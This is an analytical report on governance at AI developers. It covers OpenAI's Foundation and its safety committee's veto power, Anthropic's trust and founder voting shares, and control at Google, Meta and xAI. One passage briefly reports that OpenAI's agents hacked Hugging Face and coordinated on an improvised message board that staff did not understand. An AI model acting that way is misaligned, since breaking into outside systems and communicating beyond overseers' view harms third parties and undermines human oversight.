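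Dismissing the chief executive has probably become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of an analysis by Musk's expert witness, reports that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. The company had eight non-employee directors in September 2026, so dismissal would have required six votes. The three outside directors of 2023 would have met this threshold without Sutskever, because the rule counts only non-employees. The Foundation can also replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. If an ordinary majority of its board is enough to do this, Kolter, Christiano and four others could do it.

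On most questions, the company's directors must balance several interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation must. On safety and security, however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. A director would break this rule by approving a dangerous release for the sake of revenue, but might not if she approved it because she thought a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

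The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give Bonta that contract, but it has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

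### If the committee objects to a release

Suppose OpenAI's managers want to release a model, but testers have found that it can break into corporate networks and that the safeguards against this sometimes fail. The committee wants to wait until the safeguards work.

First, someone has to tell the committee about the failures. Kolter may attend the company's board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety. But if managers haven't told the directors about the failures, these rights do not get him the test results. The committee can ask questions and withhold approval until it has answers, but only if it knows what to ask. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took about a week to realise it. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed agents communicating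 on an improvised message board as early as May but did not understand what it meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

Its members then need to judge the evidence, but they are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that the members would approve most of what the staff recommend. But under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation is at least partly responsible.

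Next, the committee has to decide to object. Until Christiano joined in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's, so every other committee member must have been a company director. The committee is allowed to consider only the mission, but the Foundation has money at stake. It holds a warrant (a right to buy shares later at a set price) that brings it significant extra stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The warrant's incentive seems fairly weak for any single release, and the Foundation's existing stake already gives it a reason to want the company to grow.

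If the committee objected, managers might reply that the matter is not about safety and security. That would be hard to argue about a model that can hack networks, but easier about a military contract or a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking. The contract that sets the scope of the approval right is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell who would win.

The committee can stop a release by ordering a halt, provided managers comply. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more information had held up models many other times. He said the committee had met no pushback. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee's powers work, though it lacks the detail to show how long the delays lasted or how much managers minded.

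Managers who objected could appeal to the directors. The company's board could not properly overrule the committee for the sake of revenue. The Foundation's board has more freedom because it created the committee. Under the California agreement, it must notify Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not protect the members' seats, which looks like the weakest point in the arrangement. Its only terms on membership are that Kolter would be chair when the deal closed and that the chair must not be a company director. The nine directors who sit on both boards could outvote the other two and appoint more agreeable members without formally changing the committee's powers. The attorneys general might well treat this as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission, but they would have to find out about it and act.

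The company might also just release the model. The Foundation could then sue over the contract or replace the company's directors. Bonta could take OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court, which the agreement names for disputes, and Jennings could act for the charity's beneficiaries. But neither official is entitled to notice of a product launch, and the agreement provides for only quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff. A court might eventually order OpenAI to withdraw the model, but by then customers would have been using it for weeks. And winning in court would not help much if the staff took management's side, as they did in 2023.

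### Changes in the people who guard the mission

The attorneys general did not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team, so managers remain free to close them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026, and its head of safety systems announced his departure that July. With each change, the committee depends more on the remaining staff to tell it about problems.

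The Foundation was slow to build its own staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Most of the hires it has announced were for grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but it was an odd description of a body whose committee can veto the company's releases.

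In July 2026 the Foundation and the company both appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to their boards. Vélez and Vince run the financial firms Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at that point as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Christiano's appointment in September partly makes up for the safety committee's lack of staff, because he can examine technical claims himself. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

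He is also unlikely to defer to management on how serious the danger is. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by what they could verify. But he is only one member, and he has another job as an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. A drawback of the appointment is that the government loses some of his help in testing models.

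The attorneys general had required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano meets the requirement as Jennings's office worded it. The California text is less clear because it refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI also wrote on its website that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Bonta may well accept Christiano, since an outsider serves the purpose at least as well.

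### Musk's lawsuit and plans for a listing

On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. His lawyer said he would appeal (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). A win for Musk could have led to a major shake-up of OpenAI's leadership. The verdict left the October 2025 structure in place and did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The trial had more effect as a source of information, because it revealed Kolter's account of the delays and the new rule on dismissing the chief executive.

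Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the company said the listing could be some way off, because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying OpenAI needed to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

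A listing alone would leave the Foundation in control, because it would still appoint the board through the Class N shares and the company would need its consent to weaken them. But selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's ordinary stake and make it easier for the other shareholders to gather two-thirds of the votes against a director. With a 22.3% stake, the Foundation would lose such a vote if about 86% of the other shares opposed it, down from 90% at the closing. New investors might also press the Foundation to give up some of its powers before they buy.

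### Is the control real?

Robert Weissman, a co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That goes too far, because the charity's board had tried to do so in 2023, however badly, and Kolter has since described two formal delays. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* offers better support for Weissman's view, describing the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. If that is right, their power to appoint and remove the company's board adds little, because they will keep choosing themselves.

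Nonprofit control could protect management, because the Class N shares that can stop a profit-seeking investor from changing the mission can also keep an unpopular chief executive in his job. Not For Private Gain points out that if the directors' main loyalty is to the company, the shares mostly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to defend against a takeover bid by Musk.

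The case that the control is real depends on the committee and the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain thinks the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more in practice than they did when the charity ran everything, because OpenAI now has specific promises to keep and regular meetings to attend. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". By September 2026, neither she nor Bonta had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the agreements, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the threat.

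The committee can probably delay a release when its objection is specific and the delay is short. It is much more doubtful that it could hold out for months against Altman and most of the Foundation's board. OpenAI could easily resolve some of this uncertainty in its first public report on its progress towards the mission, which was due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose there when the committee had delayed or halted a release, and how.

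## Anthropic's trust, founder votes and employee shares

Anthropic splits control between two bodies, whereas at OpenAI one charity appoints the whole board of the business. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a company owned by the seven founders casts just over half the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide. Investors who bought shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 got a claim on its profits, but they cannot outvote the founders.

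The founders' extra votes are newer than the trust, which dates from 2023. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). In September it was asking shareholders to approve special voting shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without special shares, the seven founders would have had less than a quarter of the votes after the listing.

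### Five classes of shares

The table draws on NDTV Profit and on Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, with a single share | None |
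| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with a single share | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

Class N stock addresses a concern from Anthropic's early years about the influence of large investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* pointed out in 2024 that most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in the previous year came from Amazon and Google, and questioned whether its structure could withstand pressure from them. Amazon and Google now have almost no votes despite their large investments, although their shares convert to voting Class A stock if someone unconnected with them buys the shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million non-voting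 shares, about 5% of the company.

Class E is the only class that gives employees votes because they are employees. It has no say in general matters, because Classes A and F hold all of those votes. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Class E votes on special matters, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E is therefore most likely to be used in a vote to override the trust or change its powers. If the founders cannot win such a vote alone, the employees can block it.

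Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who joined early and pledged most of her stock would have far more votes than a colleague who joined last year and kept his. Anthropic presumably wanted staff to be able to give shares away without losing their say. The employees with the most votes may be the most attached to the mission, but many of them have also worked with the founders for years, so it is hard to guess which side they would take in a dispute.

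### The founders' share of the vote

For each shareholder vote, Anthropic sets the F share's weight at 50.1% of the total, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, Founder LLC would gain slightly more than a billion votes without paying for them.

The founders also own Class A shares. After the offering each of them had about 3.2% of that class, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their combined share of the vote on general matters is therefore:

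- 7 × 3.2% = 22.4% of Class A
- 22.4% × 49.9% = 11.2% of all votes
- 50.1% + 11.2% = 61.3% of all votes

Everyone else has 38.7%. The holdings include some options and restricted stock units (promises of future shares), so the founders' true figure is very slightly lower until those become shares.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they lost the votes on those shares, their total would fall to about 52.3% of the vote, still a majority. They may keep some of those votes. Amodei, for example, has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds (charitable accounts).

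Founder LLC decides by majority how to use the F share, with one vote for each founder, although some decisions need a larger majority. Any four of the seven can therefore direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Members can vote their own Class A shares differently, but three dissenting founders and every outside shareholder together would have only 43.5% of the total vote.

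If the founders cannot form a majority, for example because they split three to three with one abstaining, the F share would generally follow the split among Class A votes. The founders' own shares would roughly cancel out, so outside investors would decide. Anyone who wants to win a shareholder vote at Anthropic, including employees with their own proposal, therefore has to persuade four founders, or split the founders evenly and then win over outside investors.

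### Who wins if the trust and the founders disagree

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The Straits Times reported that when the draft prospectus first leaked in September, two of the shareholders' directors were to be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Anthropic had not named the third, according to the newspaper. In early October the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty.

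The outcome of a dispute depends on what it is about. The table assumes that the trust has filled all four seats, that its directors vote together, and that Delaware's ordinary rules apply.

| Decision | Who decides | Result if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or delaying a model | Board | The trust's directors win, 4–3 |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Board | The trust's directors win, 4–3 |
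| Electing the other three directors | Class A and Class F | The founders win |
| Selling the company or changing its charter | Board, then shareholders | Either side can block |
| Overriding the trust | Founders and employees, on thezvi's reading | The founders win if enough employees agree |

Formally, the trust has a stronger position than the founders on safety decisions. Only the trust can remove its directors without cause, so the founders cannot remove them over a disagreement.

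But the trust's majority is a single seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust's fourth seat had been vacant since May 2026, when Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned. That left three trust directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei would have had the last word on a disputed release. He could hardly have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but the trust's directors would not have had enough votes to dismiss him.

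One of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others, according to thezvi. If the trust does not fully control that seat, it can count on only three of the seven votes.

The trust also has to rely on its directors' judgement, because it chooses them but does not set the company's strategy. Anthropic insulated the trustees from any financial interest in the company, but the directors hold stock. Narasimhan has 176,050 shares, worth about $14.6 million at the offering price of $83 given in Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Hastings and Liddell each have restricted stock units worth about $780,000. Before the listing, Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares, and a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million.

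These sums are small beside the founders' stakes of nearly $20 billion each, and directors this wealthy would probably not approve a dangerous release to protect such amounts. But Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic published its prospectus in October, KSL reported. The people closest to a decision about delaying a model therefore had some financial stake in it, which the rules for trustees were meant to avoid.

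The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust still elects its own directors.

### What would end the founders' vote, or the trust

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and can also be removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the F share for nothing. The founders' vote would therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth departure. The Straits Times reports that successors also count towards the minimum, so the vote could last longer.

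As founders leave, control becomes more concentrated. If only three were left and each had one vote, two people could direct half the votes in a company that investors were expected to value at about $1.5 trillion. The founders were a close-knit group when they left OpenAI together, and Anthropic can reasonably argue that control by seven people is safer than control by one, but each departure weakens that argument.

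Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three other directors and decide general matters, while the trust keeps its four seats. The board will also become staggered, with three-year terms. Class E expires with Class F, so employees will lose their special votes at the same time as the founders lose the power to help them. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

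Removing the trust itself is more complicated. The charter in force before the listing had no provision that let other shareholders override it. Converting the T share into an ordinary one under that charter required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes, according to loops. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, similarly concluded that the T share would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the share's powers before then.

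By early October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, the trust's founding document. loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might have limited the trust's choice of directors. Critics had good reason to care more about these two documents than about the charter, because the trust is weak if shareholders can rewrite its rules, even if nobody can vote it out of the charter.

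How weak the trust is depends on the size of the majority required. If such a vote used the same weights as general matters, the founders would need about one in seven of everyone else's votes to reach two-thirds, but about three in five to reach 85%. With a two-thirds threshold, the founders could more or less decide whether the trust stays in place. With an 85% threshold, they would need broad support from outside investors or whatever extra votes Class E provides.

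If the T share ended up with someone who did not support the mission, the directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But PBC law gives directors so much latitude that this requirement would offer little protection.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. The board has since grown to seven, so a majority now takes four. The trust reached four on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, according to Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post. Kreps left in May, so the trust had its majority for less than seven weeks before the five-month vacancy.

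Anthropic planned the slow start, but the trustees were responsible for filling the vacancy. They may have had trouble finding someone suitable. loops presumed that Kreps left over a conflict of interest, and many people who understand the software business would have one. Still, the trustees' main job is to appoint directors, and five months without a majority is a poor record, especially just before a stock-market listing that would fix the balance of power for years.

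The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four became known for work in that field. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has Paul Christiano, who can check technical claims himself.

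In Aghion and Tirole's terms, trustees without this expertise have formal authority but depend on others for information. The charter requires Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a change in who owns most of the shares. According to the analysis of the earlier charter, the notice period for a sale of control was five calendar days, which is enough time for the trust to call its directors but very little for it to investigate. These examples concern transfers. For launches to ordinary customers, the trust would have to depend largely on what its directors hear at board meetings.

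Anthropic made its most important safety decision of this period before the trust had its majority. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version, built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

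A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while less careful developers continue, those developers will build the most capable models, and the pause may make nobody safer. But every developer can reason this way, and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. The new condition also made supervision harder. Trustees could check fairly easily whether management had broken the old pledge, but management can nearly always defend its judgement of whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead.

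Parallax criticises the timing, because Anthropic dropped the pledge in February, seven weeks before the trust's directors gained a majority. Those directors therefore could not have stopped the change by themselves, but they might have supported it anyway. After April, Anthropic still did not return to the idea of slowing down alone. According to thezvi, it accepted embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with access close to an employee's) in its October prospectus, but made any slowdown depend on the whole industry.

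The rewrite may have given the trust a new power. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. If this is right, trustees can get an expert opinion from outside management, which would strengthen their real authority more than another board seat would.

The best evidence of Anthropic's caution is that it has limited access to one model and not built some other products. It gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at hacking, and it has not built image or video generators. The Mythos decision was a real commercial sacrifice. The lack of image generators is weaker evidence, because Anthropic also wanted the computing power for other work. The founders favoured restraint in both cases, so neither decision shows what the trust could do if the founders opposed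 restraint.

### How much protection the trust gives

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the best-known case against the trust before the listing. It objected that Anthropic had not published the details, that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Its main concern was that anyone who could read the trust's terms would immediately conclude that it had no real power. It added in passing that it is hard to design a body to resist people with huge financial incentives, and that the terms could leave the trust powerless even if nobody intended that.

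The listing answered some of this, since anyone can now read the powers of each share class in the prospectus, but it also strengthened the founders. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor called the trust the best mechanism left for holding AI founders to their mission, admitted that this was faint praise, and warned that founder control might in effect surpass the trust's. Anthropic itself warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

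Anthropic answers the charge of entrenchment by saying that somebody has to keep short-term investors away from these decisions. This argument is more than self-interest, because outside shareholders, with 38.7% of the votes, cannot remove the trust or win a charter amendment against the founders, even if a delayed model angers them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, describes Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and influenced by investors. The new share classes make the complaint about investors much less convincing, but they don't limit the power of the founders, whom the trust is most likely to have to confront because they run the company.

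There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling management, which also counts against it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since executives may never propose what they expect the trust's directors to refuse. But there would also be no known case if the trustees approved everything, and three years is a long time for a company growing this fast to go without one visible disagreement. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing, even a year late, when the trustees gave advice and whether management took it.

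Insulation from shareholders does not remove commercial pressure either. Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That is $45–64 billion a year, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. With $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, Anthropic could easily afford to hold a model back for a few weeks. The trust's directors would know that a year-long pause would be much harder to afford.

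After OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there, TIME reported. That assurance was safer when the trust chose only a minority of the directors. Four directors could now dismiss Amodei at a single meeting, as four dismissed Altman, and the F share would not stop them. The aftermath might differ, however. OpenAI's staff had no vote and won Altman's return by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right about Class E, Anthropic's founders and employees could fight a dismissal with a vote of their own, and the trust would lose unless it had persuaded many of the staff beforehand.

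## Google, Meta and xAI: influence where founders or a parent hold the votes

Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive. Meta directors who tried to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg could expect to lose their seats, because he holds most of the votes that elect them. The directors of SpaceX, the rocket company that took over xAI in February 2026, cannot remove Elon Musk. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes.

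Employees and executives who disagree with a controlling founder or parent company can try to persuade them, hold them to terms agreed before they took control, or put pressure on them by protesting or leaving. Google's staff and the founders of its AI laboratory, DeepMind, have tried all three since 2014.

### Who holds the votes

All three companies have supervoting shares with ten votes each, like Marram's.

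| Company | Controlling holders | Share of votes | Share of the company owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 52.7% | Less than 11% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Musk | About 82% | About 42% before the listing |

The ownership figure for Page and Brin comes from a shareholder proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page run by PRI, a network of responsible investors. Page and Brin have a majority only if they vote together, so someone who persuaded one of them could defeat the other with enough support from outside shareholders.

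Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes on his own. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the voting power, or about 5.18 billion votes, took part in its annual meeting on 27 May. *Meta AGM Results*, by corpgov, reports that Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion votes, which is 66% of the votes at the meeting and 61% of all votes.

Musk has the firmest control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would have 82.4% of the votes after the company's June listing, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer. Holders of the supervoting Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He would in effect have to vote for his own dismissal, as Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* points out. SpaceX is a Texas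 corporation, so the Delaware rules that govern Anthropic and OpenAI do not apply to it.

Google's employees get hardly any votes with their pay. The company's stock plan issues Class C shares, and its directors asked shareholders in 2026 to add 200 million more, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Only Class A and Class B holders could vote at the meeting (Alphabet, 2026), so an engineer with $2 million of Class C stock has no vote on who runs the company.

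### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders were in their strongest position before they sold the company. Google bought the London laboratory in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. As part of the deal, founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had asked for an ethics board and a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. Google agreed, but neither company ever disclosed who sat on the board. Outsiders could not tell whether the board had refused anything or how often it met.

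The founders then spent years trying to get something stronger. They suggested giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. The Verge Today attributes this account to Parmy Olson, who reported on the talks for *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. The founders wanted a company limited by guarantee, a British structure with no shareholders. Alphabet would have kept funding the research in return for an exclusive licence to use it, provided it kept DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance.

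The legal form mattered because DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary. A parent appoints its subsidiary's directors and can replace them. It therefore controls both sides of any contract between the two companies and can change the terms, which makes such a contract weak protection. With no shareholders, DeepMind would have had directors whom Alphabet could not dismiss and who could have sued over a breach.

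Even if DeepMind had become independent, its founders would have needed Alphabet's money. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off a DeepMind debt of about £1.1 billion that year. An independent DeepMind could have refused to let Google build a weapon with its research, but Google could then have cut its budget the next year. The founders would therefore have had less real than formal authority over how Google used their work.

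In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations over DeepMind's independence had ended (Fudzilla, 2021). Google thought independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the laboratory. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join. Such a board might well catch a careless project, but it could not stop Google's leaders from doing what they wanted.

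Google's refusal is easy to understand. DeepMind's founders had sold it the company in 2014 and were now asking it to fund the laboratory while giving up control. Their main leverage by then was that they could leave, but that would have meant abandoning the research, the computers and most of their colleagues.

Hassabis gained influence in another way in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put him in charge of both. He had earlier criticized haste. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) recalls that he told TIME in November 2022, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." As head of the merged laboratory, he probably has more say over how Google develops AI than he would have had at an independent DeepMind that licensed its work to a rival team. But Alphabet can replace him, and the promise about military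 use did not last.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's employees later won the same promise for the whole company, after protesting against Project Maven. This was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied software for it. Many employees found out only in early 2018. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About 3,100 people had signed the letter when it became public in April. The number later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned.

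On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI Principles in which Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google finished the existing contract and kept the right to do other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

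The signatories were fewer than one in twenty of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, whereas about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter that brought Altman back. A small minority was enough at Google largely because the company would lose little revenue by agreeing. Greene reportedly put the contract at $9 million. Leaked emails suggested that some executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year, but even that was about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Google also badly needed AI researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere, and it did not want them to think of it as an arms company.

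For a while the principles affected much larger decisions. In October 2018 Google pulled out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with them. Its lack of some required security certifications may also have contributed. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion. Google was moving back towards military customers, although selling them cloud computing does not necessarily break a promise about weapons.

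On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the weapons pledge. In a blog post defending the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. They may well have been sincere, since Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and many people had changed their minds about defence work. But Hassabis had sold his company on the understanding that its technology would stay out of military use, a condition similar to the pledge Google had now dropped.

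The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Staff had no formal right to defend it, and Google could change it without getting their consent, warning them or putting the change to anyone outside management. The pledge depended on management believing that breaking it would do Google more harm than keeping it, and by 2025 management was much less likely to believe that. Google had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, its competitors were taking defence work, and many of the people who signed the letter had presumably left.

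The decision on Maven itself held up better. Google let the contract lapse and other companies took over the work, which left later executives nothing to quietly reverse. Employees with temporary leverage therefore seem to do better by asking for a specific act, such as ending a contract, than for a policy. A policy needs somebody with the power to enforce it, which may be why some of DeepMind's London staff turned to a union after Google dropped the pledge.

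### Two later disputes at Google

Employee protest also ended one attempt at outside oversight. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees called for the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it. The council could only have given advice, so it would have been a weak safeguard, but Google did not replace it with a stronger one.

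Employees had less success when the dispute was about managers' authority over research. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest, around half as many as had signed over Maven, and she did not return. The number of signatures probably mattered less than what Google would have had to concede. It could drop a small contract without giving up any control over its staff, but giving way on the paper would have meant letting researchers overrule their managers on what to publish.

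### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that xAI's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact" on society and the environment overall, and that Nevada law required a yearly assessment against that purpose and a published report. xAI apparently never published one.

xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC obtained and TipRanks summarised. It did not announce the change. Earlier that year Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later in May, but there is no public evidence that investors had asked it to drop the status.

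For at least a year, hardly anyone noticed that xAI no longer had public benefit status. In May 2025, Fortune still listed it among the AI companies with that status (Fortune, 2025), and one of Musk's lawyers described it that way in a court filing against OpenAI. A legal advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, finally found the record of the change.

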